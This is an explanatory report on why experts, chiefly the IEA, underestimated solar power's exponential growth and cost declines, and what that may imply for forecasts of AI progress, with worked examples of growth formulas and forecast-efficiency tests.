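# Expert underprediction of exponential technology trends, and what it implies about AI forecasts

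## What does it mean to underpredict a technology trend?

Forecasters underpredict a technology trend when the technology advances further or faster than they forecast. Experts have underpredicted several technologies that grew exponentially, solar power above all. Some writers infer that AI experts probably also underpredicted progress when neural networks began to improve with more computation, more data and larger models, which researchers call deep-learning scaling.

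The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes a strong version of the inference from solar to AI. It argues that people underestimated solar because they failed to consider exponential growth, and that they are making the same mistake about AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is more careful and addresses only the stock reply that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves that start exponentially and then flatten). Alexander grants that exponentials flatten, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h, but objects to the habit of assuming that the curve will bend at the moment of one's own analysis. The essay's examples are United Nations birth-rate projections, solar projections and an early-2026 attempt to fit a levelling-off curve to AI capabilities.

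A list of past forecasts that were too low isn't enough to support either version. The forecasts must have been low for a reason that also applies to AI, and some of them may not have been forecasts at all.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per period. Suppose the world installs 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity this year, and these annual additions grow by 40% a year. Additions will be 14 GW next year, 19.6 GW the year after, and about 289 GW (10 × 1.4¹⁰) in ten years. A forecast that additions will stay at 10 GW is 4 GW too low after one year, which looks like an ordinary error, but it is too low by a factor of 29 after ten. Even a forecaster who expected 20% annual growth would predict only about 62 GW in the tenth year.

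If annual additions stay flat at 10 GW, total capacity still rises, so a chart of the total can make a flat projection look like a forecast of healthy growth. Over the ten years, flat additions would total 100 GW, while the growing industry would add about 977 GW.

The doubling time, here just over two years, is often easier to think with than the percentage. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives two rules of thumb: something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. (At 40% the first rule gives 1.8 years, a little too short; it works better for small percentages.)

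On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth is then a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The flat projection is a horizontal line that starts from the trend line at the date of publication. People who work with such trends prefer this scale because a real slowdown shows up as a bend, while on an ordinary chart nearly all of the growth seems to happen in the last few years. Psychologists study whether people misjudge compounding when they have no such chart, a tendency they call exponential growth bias.

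### Two formulas for falling costs

Costs can fall exponentially too, and the usual formula for this is named after Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) recounts that in 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and expected similar progress for another decade or longer. In the better-known version of the law, the number doubles every two years, which is growth of about 40% a year.

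Researchers have since applied the same shape to the costs of many other technologies. In the Moore's law model, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the production:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, p_t is the cost after t years, and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that solar modules have become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980. At that rate, μ is about −0.105 and the cost halves every six and a half years.

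Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for aeroplanes, and it ties cost to experience rather than to the calendar: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything that producers have made so far. If Q is cumulative production,

$$p = p_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{\omega}$$

and each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^ω. The energy researcher Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, puts the historical decline for solar at 20–25% per doubling, so ω lies between about −0.32 and −0.42.

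Moore's law makes progress depend only on time, while Wright's law makes it depend on cumulative production, but the two give the same curve when cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting Q = Q₀e^{rt} into Wright's law, where r is the growth rate of cumulative production, gives p = p₀e^{ωrt}, which is the Moore's law model with μ = ωr. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked it on 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values were close to those implied by μ = ωr.

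In the solar example, if production grows by an illustrative 40% a year, r is about 0.336. With a 20% cost decline per doubling, ω is −0.322 and μ is −0.108, so the cost falls by about 10% a year. That is close to the decline that Farmer and Lafond report.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different cost forecasts when production stops growing. If annual additions have long grown by 40% a year and now stand at 10 GW, the cumulative total is 35 GW. Ten more years of that growth bring the total to about 1,012 GW, nearly five doublings, and under Wright's law the cost falls by 66%. If additions instead stay at 10 GW a year, the total reaches 135 GW, just under two doublings, and the cost falls by 35%. The Moore's law model gives a 66% fall in both cases. So if growth continues, an analyst who trusts Wright's law but assumes flat additions will underpredict the fall in cost as well as the additions,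 and the high projected cost will make the flat additions look reasonable.

Which formula to use depends on the question. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) finds the Moore's law model more convenient than Wright's law, and just as good, for a business-as-usual forecast of costs in a given year. Forecasting the cost on a given date with Wright's law requires forecasting production first. Wright's law can answer a policy question, such as how much cheaper panels would become if governments paid for more of them, but only if production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs probably also increase production, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

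### A scenario is not a forecast

A forecast is a statement about what will happen. A scenario is a projection of what would follow from stated assumptions, and it can be sound even if those assumptions never come true. The difference matters because the well-known solar projections come from scenarios, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes in its annual *World Energy Outlook*.

IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) states that readers should not treat any scenario in the *Outlook* as a forecast. Some scenarios are normative, meaning they start with a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and work out a path to it. Others are exploratory, meaning they start with present conditions and follow them forward. The Current Policies Scenario, for example, assumes no change in energy policy beyond what governments had firmly in place in August 2026. If governments then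 pass new subsidies and solar grows faster, the scenario was not wrong, because it only described growth without those subsidies.

This defence is limited because the Current Policies Scenario assumes more than unchanged laws. According to IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), it also assumes slow progress against obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance, so it tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they recently have. The agency itself warns against calling the scenario "business as usual", because business as usual in a fast-changing industry would mean that the change continues. A low number in such a scenario can therefore come from the policy assumption or from a judgement about technology, and only the judgement is evidence about the experts.

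Outsiders can also check whether a scenario is consistent with its own premises. Koomey does this with an older IEA scenario in which governments renewed their policies as they expired, yet annual solar additions stayed nearly level for two decades. Koomey asks why the same policies would stop producing growth if they had driven it in the past. Even at that level, two decades of additions would keep raising cumulative production, so panels would keep getting cheaper. This kind of criticism doesn't depend on how much solar was later built.

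Readers tend to take scenarios as forecasts. When the IEA's Current Policies Scenario returned in November 2025 after several years' absence, many newspapers reported that oil and gas consumption would keep rising through 2050 (Sustainability by Numbers, *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*). The IEA also publishes forecasts, which are a fairer test of its judgement than its scenarios. Its *Renewable electricity* (2026) belongs to a series that calls its solar figures forecasts, and those figures run to 2031.

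### Low, biased, or slow to learn

Even a real forecast can be too low without the forecaster having made a mistake. Suppose annual additions are 10 GW, and a forecaster sees an even chance that 40% annual growth continues for a decade, taking them to 289 GW, or that they stay at 10 GW. The average of the two outcomes is about 150 GW. That forecast is too low by almost half if growth continues and fifteen times too high if it stops. It is a sensible number to publish given those odds, even though it will be badly wrong either way.

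A single miss doesn't show that a forecaster was careless. Lafond and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear whether a forecast error is statistically large without knowing how much error to expect, which varies with the technology and grows with the number of years ahead. Systematic bias means that errors lean the same way across many forecasts. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In that case, unlike with solar, the experts expected too much of the technology.

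Economists' standard check for systematic forecast errors is to plot outcomes against forecasts and fit a straight line. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed it in 1969, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains it. If the forecasts are efficient, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Any other slope means that the forecasts would have helped predict their own errors. The check can mislead when applied to a panel's average forecast, because the average can fail even if every member made good use of partial information.

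Underreaction is a narrower charge than underprediction. It means changing a forecast by less than the evidence available at the time warranted. The forecaster at 150 GW underpredicted without underreacting. If the forecast rose only to 160 GW after five more years of 40% growth, that would look like underreaction. Forecasters can also underreact while overpredicting progress, as nuclear analysts would have done if they kept their cost estimates low while actual costs came in high. An IMF (1996) article on forecasts for the industrial countries similarly found that inflation forecasts were generally unbiased but their errors came in runs, which suggests that forecasters took time to recognise a changed environment.

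The claim about AI experts is that they underreact to evidence. Establishing it requires showing both that their forecasts were too low and what the evidence warranted at the time.

### Nordhaus's test

We can look for underreaction using only a forecaster's revisions, without settling what the right forecast would have been. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. A forecast is weakly efficient if the forecaster has made full use of past forecasts, in which case earlier revisions should not help predict later ones.

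Suppose an analyst raises a forecast for 2030 this year, and everyone can tell from the analyst's past revisions that another increase will follow next year. Then the analyst already has grounds for the second increase and should make it now. After that, only new information should change the forecast, and nobody can predict whether it will push the forecast up or down.

The test needs a series of forecasts of one fixed event. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on British inflation, uses a survey that asked for the same year's inflation every month for about two years, typically 23 times. If F_t is the forecast at time t, the revision is r_t = F_t − F_{t−1}, and the test fits

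$$r_t = \beta + \lambda r_{t-1} + u_t$$

where u_t is the unpredictable part. Efficiency requires λ to be zero. A positive λ means that increases tend to follow increases, which is the mark of a forecaster who takes in news a little at a time. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and 50 of them showed positive correlation between revisions.

A long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. If ten revisions were independent and equally likely to go up or down, the probability of all ten going up would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

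Real revisions do not behave like coin tosses, though, and only some of the reasons count against the forecaster. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. The test is meant to detect this fault, which is not universal; *Forecasting* also describes research in which people overreact to news. A less damning reason is that revisions can overlap. When an agency raises its figures for 2030, 2035 and 2040 in the same edition, it has usually responded to one piece of news, so counting three revisions overstates the evidence.

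Lopsided risk, which matters most for exponential trends, can also lead a rational forecaster to revise upward year after year. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each year brings a 10% chance that growth stops for good. Each year that growth continues, the forecast for the target year rises a little. In the year that growth stops, the forecast collapses. The revisions average out to zero, as efficiency requires, but the chance of ten increases in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who saw only those ten increases could not tell this forecaster from one who refuses to learn. Telling them apart requires either the size of the revisions as well as their direction, or data on many technologies, so that some of the feared collapses have had a chance to happen. For probability forecasts, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives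 a test that uses size, based on the result that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move exactly as much as that person's uncertainty shrinks.

This does not apply to scenarios. An agency that counts only the policies already in force will raise its solar figures every time governments add a policy, even if everyone saw the policy coming. Because this method makes revisions predictable, ten consecutive increases in a current-policies scenario are weaker evidence of underreaction than ten in a forecast.

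## How wrong were official projections of solar power, and why?

The International Energy Agency publishes its better-known solar power scenarios in the annual *World Energy Outlook* and its forecasts in separate renewables market reports. Both were far too low for most of the past two decades.

### The *Outlook* scenarios

In its 2010 edition the agency projected that the world would have 197 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2025. The world had 2,383 GW. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares that edition's New Policies Scenario with counts from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body:

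| End of year | Projected in 2010 (GW) | Installed (GW) | Installed ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 | 222 | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 | 710 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 | 2,383 | 12.1 |

The scenario projected 294 GW of solar capacity in 2030, a level the world passed in 2017. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) compares the 2010 edition's projection for 2017, about 85 GW, with the actual 402 GW. The industry installed 98.9 GW in 2017 alone, more than the total capacity the agency had projected for that year.

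The factor of 12 reflects errors in both the level of capacity and its growth rate. After five years, the scenario was already too low by a factor of 3.9. Over the next ten, capacity grew by about 13% a year in the scenario but by about 27% a year in reality, which widened the gap by a further factor of 3.1.

The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the agency's projections against actual annual solar additions in a chart that Koomey calls iconic. The curve of actual additions rises steeply, while the line for each edition's projection starts from that year's point on the curve and runs almost level. Each line starts higher than the last because the agency has included the latest installations. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) plots the editions from 2009 to 2020 in the same way.

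"Flat" is a slight exaggeration for the 2010 edition. Its figures imply additions of 10.6 GW a year in the late 2010s and 19.4 GW a year in the late 2020s, so the agency expected the market to grow, but not to double in a decade. On IRENA's figures, actual additions averaged about 98 GW a year from 2016 to 2020 and 335 GW a year from 2021 to 2025.

Any forecaster can look foolish if critics pick only its worst edition, and the 2010 edition is a popular target. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 for the peer-reviewed journal *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* and summarise the results in a 2025 article, *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable electricity were too low throughout, and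 the solar projections were the furthest off.

The agency's success in forecasting energy demand suggests general competence, but it is a weak test of whether the same people could forecast something that doubles every three years, because demand grows slowly. *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that world energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, just below its average for the previous decade. At that rate, a forecast of no growth at all would be only about 12% too low after ten years.

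Lopez and colleagues themselves argue for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, and their modelling has 63.4 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts) of solar by 2050. The highest figure in any edition they reviewed is 15.5 TW. It is too early to check either number, but their criticism of the agency's past projections doesn't depend on their own figure.

### The agency's defence

In 2018 the International Energy Agency told DW that its critics had "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", which it said contains scenarios based on actual government policies, not predictions. The agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, made the same point about the 2025 edition, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*.

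The *Outlook* did restrict these projections to existing policies. We can test whether that restriction explains the low numbers, because if it does, scenarios with bolder policies should have been about right or too high.

Official scenarios that assumed stronger policies were also too low. Koomey compares three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions of the IEA's World Energy Outlook. Assuming that policies would be renewed when they expired, instead of lapsing, raised projected annual solar additions in 2040 by almost 100% in the 2017 edition and by about 50% in the 2018 edition. The Sustainable Development Scenario, which assumed much more aggressive policies, roughly doubled them again. But additions in the middle scenario stayed around 100 GW a year for two decades, so even the most aggressive scenario reached only about 200 GW a year by 2040. According to IRENA, the world added an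 average of about 290 GW a year from 2021 to 2024.

More strikingly, Lopez and colleagues report that annual solar additions in the 2022 edition's net-zero scenario peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world installed about that much in 2025 without net-zero policies. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’* (Evans, 2026) reports that the agency still has the world on course for at least 2.4C of warming this century. The 657 GW was never the agency's estimate of the possible maximum, because a net-zero scenario can reach its goal with less solar and more of something else. But if policy had been the main constraint on solar, the industry should not have reached the peak of the agency's most ambitious scenario fifteen years early under ordinary policies.

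The market reports, which the agency's spokesperson pointed DW towards, are a cleaner test. They contain forecasts for about five years ahead, with a "main case" and a more optimistic "accelerated case" that assumes better policies. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, compares three successive forecasts of the renewable capacity that the world would add from 2022 to 2026. The forecast rose from 1,092 GW in the 2020 report to 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022.

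With 2026 nearly over, we can estimate that renewable additions for 2022–2026 will total roughly 3,200 GW. The agency expects 4,770 GW from 2026 to 2031. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* gives this as 57% more than in 2020–2025, which implies about 3,040 GW for those earlier six years. The agency counted 280 GW for 2020 and expected 2021 to be similar, which leaves about 2,480 GW for 2022–2025. It expects another 733 GW in 2026.

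The 2020 forecast was therefore too low by a factor of nearly three. The forecast from December 2022, when the first of the five years was almost over, was still 40% too low. These totals include wind, hydropower and other sources, but most of the capacity is solar, which accounted for 605 of the 800 GW that the agency first counted for 2025. These were forecasts, so the defence that scenarios are not forecasts does not apply to them.

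### Did the agency underreact?

A large error alone doesn't show underreaction. Nordhaus's test for underreaction is whether one revision helps predict the next, and the agency's forecasts for 2022–2026 seem to do badly on it. The agency raised its forecast by 404 GW in 2021 and 424 GW in 2022, and still had about 1,280 GW to add after that. Anyone who expected more increases after the first would have been right.

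Some of the error came from events that forecasters in 2020 had no way to know about. The agency attributed its 2022 revision, which it called its largest ever, to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. High fossil fuel prices had made renewables more attractive, and governments had responded with new policies. Gabbatiss lists a new five-year plan in China, the European Union's plan to stop relying on Russian gas, and the Inflation Reduction Act in the United States. Forecasters knew about all of these by December 2022, but their forecast that month was still 40% too low.

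The agency also raised its forecast of wind and solar additions in 2021 twice. In May 2021, Evans found that the agency's forecast was over 25% above the one it had published six months before and nearly 40% above the one from a year before. These figures imply that the November 2020 increase was about 12%. The agency made the first forecast early in the pandemic, when it expected serious damage to the industry. The damage was mostly confined to the first quarter of 2020, so the first increase corrected for a fear that had been reasonable. The second increase is harder to excuse because it took the main forecast above the accelerated case the agency had published six months earlier.

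The two series are consistent with slow learning but can't establish it alone, because two short series are too few for a regression and these overlap in time, so they partly record a response to the same events. The forecasts that the agency made immediately after good news are more informative. In 2020 the world added 45% more renewable capacity than in 2019, and the agency described this as an "exceptional" level that would become the "new normal" in 2021 and 2022. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) reports that the agency counted about 135 GW of new solar capacity in 2020 and forecast 145 GW for 2021 and 162 GW for 2022, which is growth of 7% and then 12%.

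Here the agency raised its starting point to the latest figure but assumed the growth that had produced it was over. Hoekstra's chart shows the same pattern in each edition.

### Other forecasters

Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In May 2021 the agency's forecast for that year was 145 GW, lower than those of its commercial rivals. PV Tech gives a range of 160 to 209 GW from the research firm BloombergNEF and 181 GW from the consultancy IHS Markit. In 2019 BloombergNEF had forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021, so by 2021 its new low case was above its old high case. The firm acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to or well below the actual path. Another consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, predicted in 2019 that annual installations would peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, but they exceeded that in 2020.

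Even people who campaigned for solar aimed too low. *From 'crazy vision' to 698 GW* (2026) describes a September 2012 initiative that called for the world to install 300 GW a year by 2025, and puts the actual figure at 698 GW. The 300 GW figure was a target, which advocates presumably set as high as they dared.

Koomey and colleagues examined the version of the National Energy Modeling System that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, used for its 1999 outlook. As Koomey recalls, they found three levels of arbitrary limits on how much wind power the model could include, and these kept wind out even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. The finding concerns wind and doesn't measure the EIA's solar errors, but it shows that a second official forecaster had a mechanism that could produce such errors.

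Nearly all forecasters underestimated solar power, so an explanation that applies only to the International Energy Agency can't account for the shared error. Something particular to the agency may still explain why its projections were lower than its rivals'.

### Why the numbers were too low

Policy assumptions explain some of the error, because forecasts change when laws do. After the United States extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020, Wood Mackenzie raised its US forecast for 2021–2024 by 17%. But the agency also failed to foresee that solar would become cheap enough for developers to need less government support. The biggest changes in its May 2021 forecast were for China, where, Evans reports, it found more projects going ahead without additional subsidies than it had expected.

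Limits in the models may also have kept the projections low. Koomey suspects that the agency's model, like the EIA's, capped the share of electricity that could come from sources that vary with the weather. Lopez and colleagues write that the model seems to include grid-scale batteries but not those in homes and electric cars, and that it makes little use of surplus solar electricity to produce hydrogen and synthetic fuels. Both omissions would make a solar-heavy grid look harder to run than it would be.

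These features could well hold down a projection for 2050, when solar might dominate the grid, but they don't explain an error in 2015 well, because solar was then a minor source almost everywhere. Koomey notes that a limit on solar's share should slow growth gradually as the share rises, yet projected annual additions stopped growing in the first year. It seems more likely that the forecasters assumed constant annual additions from the start than that their projected growth ran into a limit.

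Pessimistic cost assumptions clearly contributed to the low projections. Developers spend nearly all of a solar farm's money before it produces anything, so its electricity costs much more if they borrow at a high interest rate. In the 2020 *Outlook*, the agency made a major update to its assumptions about financing costs, and Evans reports that this significantly raised projected growth. (The next section covers whether experts also forecast the cost of the panels themselves badly.) But the forecasts were still too low. The agency raised its short-term forecasts by a quarter six months later and by more in the two reports after that. And because Wright's law ties costs to deployment, the agency's pessimism about either one could have seemed to justify its pessimism about the other.

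Critics quoted by DW go further and blame institutional interests. Claudia Kemfert, an energy economist at the German Institute for Economic Research, said the agency had probably left out some of the costs of fossil and nuclear power for political and economic reasons. Sven Teske, of Sydney's Institute for Sustainable Futures, had heard unofficially that someone "basically dictated" the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, said the agency reflected its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. The agency's nuclear projections are consistent with these claims. In 2010 it expected 470 GW of capacity by the end of 2017, but the world had 353 GW.

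I don't think this accounts for much of the solar error. Teske's evidence is hearsay, and taking government plans at face value would produce the same pattern of errors. It would overstate nuclear power, which depends on such plans, and understate solar, which households and small firms can buy for themselves. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie sell research to the solar industry, among others, and had no obvious reason to underestimate its growth. The agency's renewables forecast from 2021 was too low by more than half, even though the agency published its first net-zero scenario that year and Birol was publicly celebrating wind and solar. At most, institutional loyalty might explain why the agency's forecasts were lower than its rivals'.

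That leaves slow updating as the best-supported cause. It fits the agency's forecasts and scenarios, as well as other forecasters' projections. It also explains why the projections corrected the level but discarded the growth rate. It doesn't explain why forecasters kept updating slowly. They may have misjudged compounding or feared that subsidies would disappear, and their projections would look the same either way.

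### The slowdown of 2026

Forecasters expect annual solar additions to fall in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the agency expects the world to add 547 GW this year, down from 634 GW in 2025. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from 655 GW. GlobalData also expects a fall, the first since 2018 by its count, followed by a recovery from 2027 (*Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*, Power Technology, 2026).

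Comparisons like these are only reliable when all the figures come from the same organisation. IRENA counts 510 GW of solar capacity added in 2025. The International Energy Agency first counted 605 GW and later 634 GW, and the trade association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, as reported in PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because some organisations measure the capacity of the panels and others the smaller amount that can reach the grid. These differences are larger than the fall being measured, so mixing sources can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was.

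China is the main cause. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) gives the agency's first count, in which China installed 368 GW in 2025, up from 324 GW in 2024. In June 2025 the government replaced fixed payments for new wind and solar projects with competitive auctions. Developers must now sell on the open market, where midday prices have collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that developers are postponing projects that miss their required rate of return, typically 6.5% for large state-owned firms and 8% for others.

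China added almost 55% less solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026). That overstates the fall for the whole year because the 2025 period includes the months before the reform, and Chinese installations were already notably lower in the second half of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Global solar*. BloombergNEF expects a full-year drop of 37%, from 383 GW to 243 GW.

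BloombergNEF told clients that most analysts had seriously underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but that in 2026 their forecasts proved too optimistic. In December 2025 the firm forecast 649 GW of installations for 2026, which it later cut to 584 GW. *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) describes the December forecast as a pullback, with China slowing and the rest of the world growing, but China slowed more than the firm expected.

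BloombergNEF's solar forecasts for China in 2026, which Joule Post compares, are a small example of Nordhaus's test applied to falling forecasts. The firm forecast 341 GW in December 2025, about 311 GW in August, 271 GW in October and 243 GW at the end of November. All three revisions were downward. Three independent revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence. But it is what we should expect if analysts are slow to absorb news of any kind, which would make their forecasts too low while growth continues and too high when it stops.

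The International Energy Agency did better this time. In October 2025, it forecast almost 600 GW of new solar capacity for 2025 and a drop to over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The 2025 figure is about 5% below the agency's latest count, but the year was already three-quarters over. The 2026 figure is a better test of its forecasting, and it looks close to right. BloombergNEF largely missed the drop in a forecast two months later.

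The 14% fall in annual solar additions that the agency expects for 2026 does not vindicate its old flat projections. They could be defended as allowing for the risk of a sudden stop, but nothing in the record supports a risk as large as that defence requires. By SolarPower Europe's counts, annual additions grew by about 27% a year between 2017 and 2025. If the alternative to another year of such growth is a 14% fall, a flat forecast for the next year matches the average expectation only if the chance of a fall is about two in three. If the alternative is a collapse by half, the chance must still be more than one in three, every year. Even after the 2026 fall, the world would still be adding more than fifty times as much solar a year as the agency projected for the mid-2010s.

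### Has the bias ended?

The underprediction seems to have ended in forecasts one year ahead, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) has also been revising its forecasts down. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook* (2025) gives the cut as 900 GW, from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, but most of that seems to come from comparing periods of different lengths. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) puts the like-for-like reduction for 2025–2030 at 248 GW, or 5%, and over 70% of it was solar. The IEA attributed the reduction to the early end of US tax incentives and to the Chinese auctions.

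The November 2026 market report cut its forecast for China again, by nearly 116 GW over 2026–2030. (Kizhakedath's headline gives the cut as 13%, but Joule Post's figure of 5% fits better with the 2,520 GW of renewables that the agency expects China to add by 2031.) These cuts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency simply defers to official plans, since it still expects China to beat its own 2030 target for wind and solar by almost 30%.

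It is still unclear how accurate the agency's forecasts are over five years, because it is again forecasting nearly flat annual additions. It expects 3.6 TW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), an average of 600 GW a year, compared with 634 GW in 2025. Excluding 2026, which it expects to be weak, the average is still only about 611 GW. Its forecast for 2030 is 632 GW, almost the same as the 2025 figure and down from the nearly 700 GW it forecast a year earlier.

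In the Current Policies Scenario of the 2025 *Outlook*, additions also stay flat, at around 540 GW a year to 2035, largely because grids struggle to absorb more solar, according to pv magazine. Actual additions in the year of publication were already higher. The 2026 edition kept the same main scenarios: current policies, stated policies (which adds firmly developed plans not yet in force) and net zero. Evans reports that they changed little, although a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. Criticism of the projections has continued. *“Reality keeps surprising the IEA” when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026), which appeared in the week of the agency's new market report, presented a new book on the agency's consistent underestimation of solar.

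Forecasters have better reasons to project flat annual installations now than they did in 2010. BloombergNEF points to low prices at the hours when panels produce most and to rising curtailment, in which grid operators switch off solar plants because the grid can't use their output. The argument that solar's share would hit limits was premature for fifteen years, but the limits are real. The agency is also no longer an outlier. Øvrebø reports that BloombergNEF forecasts 658 GW of new solar in 2030, compared with the 655 GW it counted in 2025. Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, expected in 2025 that annual installations would reach 1,000 GW by 2030 at the latest.

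Whose forecast is right will probably depend on growth outside China. On BloombergNEF's figures, the rest of the world installed 272 GW in 2025 and will install 313 GW in 2026, a 15% increase in a year when the global total falls. If that rate continues and China stays at 243 GW, the world will add about 790 GW in 2030. The agency's forecast would then be 20% too low, an ordinary error for a forecast four years ahead, but another underestimate.

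## Would simple trend lines have beaten the experts on energy costs?

Simple trend lines would have beaten the experts on most of the energy costs that researchers have checked, although the trend lines also usually gave costs that were too high. The main evidence is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021).

### Experts and models in 2019

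In expert elicitation, researchers follow a structured procedure to get probability estimates from specialists. The specialists give ranges as well as central estimates, so researchers can check both later. In one elicitation about solar panels, the interviewer explained common biases and asked each expert what had made panels cheaper between 2005 and 2015. The expert then assessed the remaining barriers before estimating costs in 2030.

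Meng and colleagues found six energy technologies, including solar and onshore wind, with both expert forecasts and records of actual costs. The expert forecasts in their database date from 2007 to 2016. They also ran four models that extended past trends for these technologies from various starting years, using either Wright's law or Moore's law. They compared both sets of forecasts, made at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019.

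CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* compares cost forecasts from experts and models for six energy technologies. Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges did so much more often than the experts'. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But the medians from both methods were above the actual cost for five of the six.

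The experts' central estimates were therefore too high, and their ranges were too narrow to allow for the error. The models' central estimates were also too high, but their wider ranges included more of the outcomes. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

A Moore's law model extends an exponential trend, so its errors can't come from underestimating compounding. If its forecasts were still too high, costs must have fallen faster than before. So some of the experts' error came from not foreseeing an acceleration, which is more forgivable than failing to extend a trend.

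The six technologies are a small sample, and they weren't independent. Meng and colleagues attribute the general underestimate of progress to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Every forecast ended in 2019, so one unexpected change of this kind could have made nearly all of them too high. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

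### How far off the solar projections were

The size of the error is clearest for solar. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and which inform the United Nations' climate reports. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, while the projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%.

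Compounding turns these rates into very different costs at the end of the decade:

| Annual decline | 2020 cost as a share of 2010 cost | Ratio to actual 2020 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% | 3.9 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% | 2.7 |
| 10% (long-run trend) | 35% | 1.8 |
| 15% (actual) | 20% | 1.0 |

The comparison is rough because the 10% row uses the long-run trend for modules, while the other rows refer to complete systems. It suggests that a trend line would have been too high by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a large error but much smaller than the average projection's factor of 3.9.

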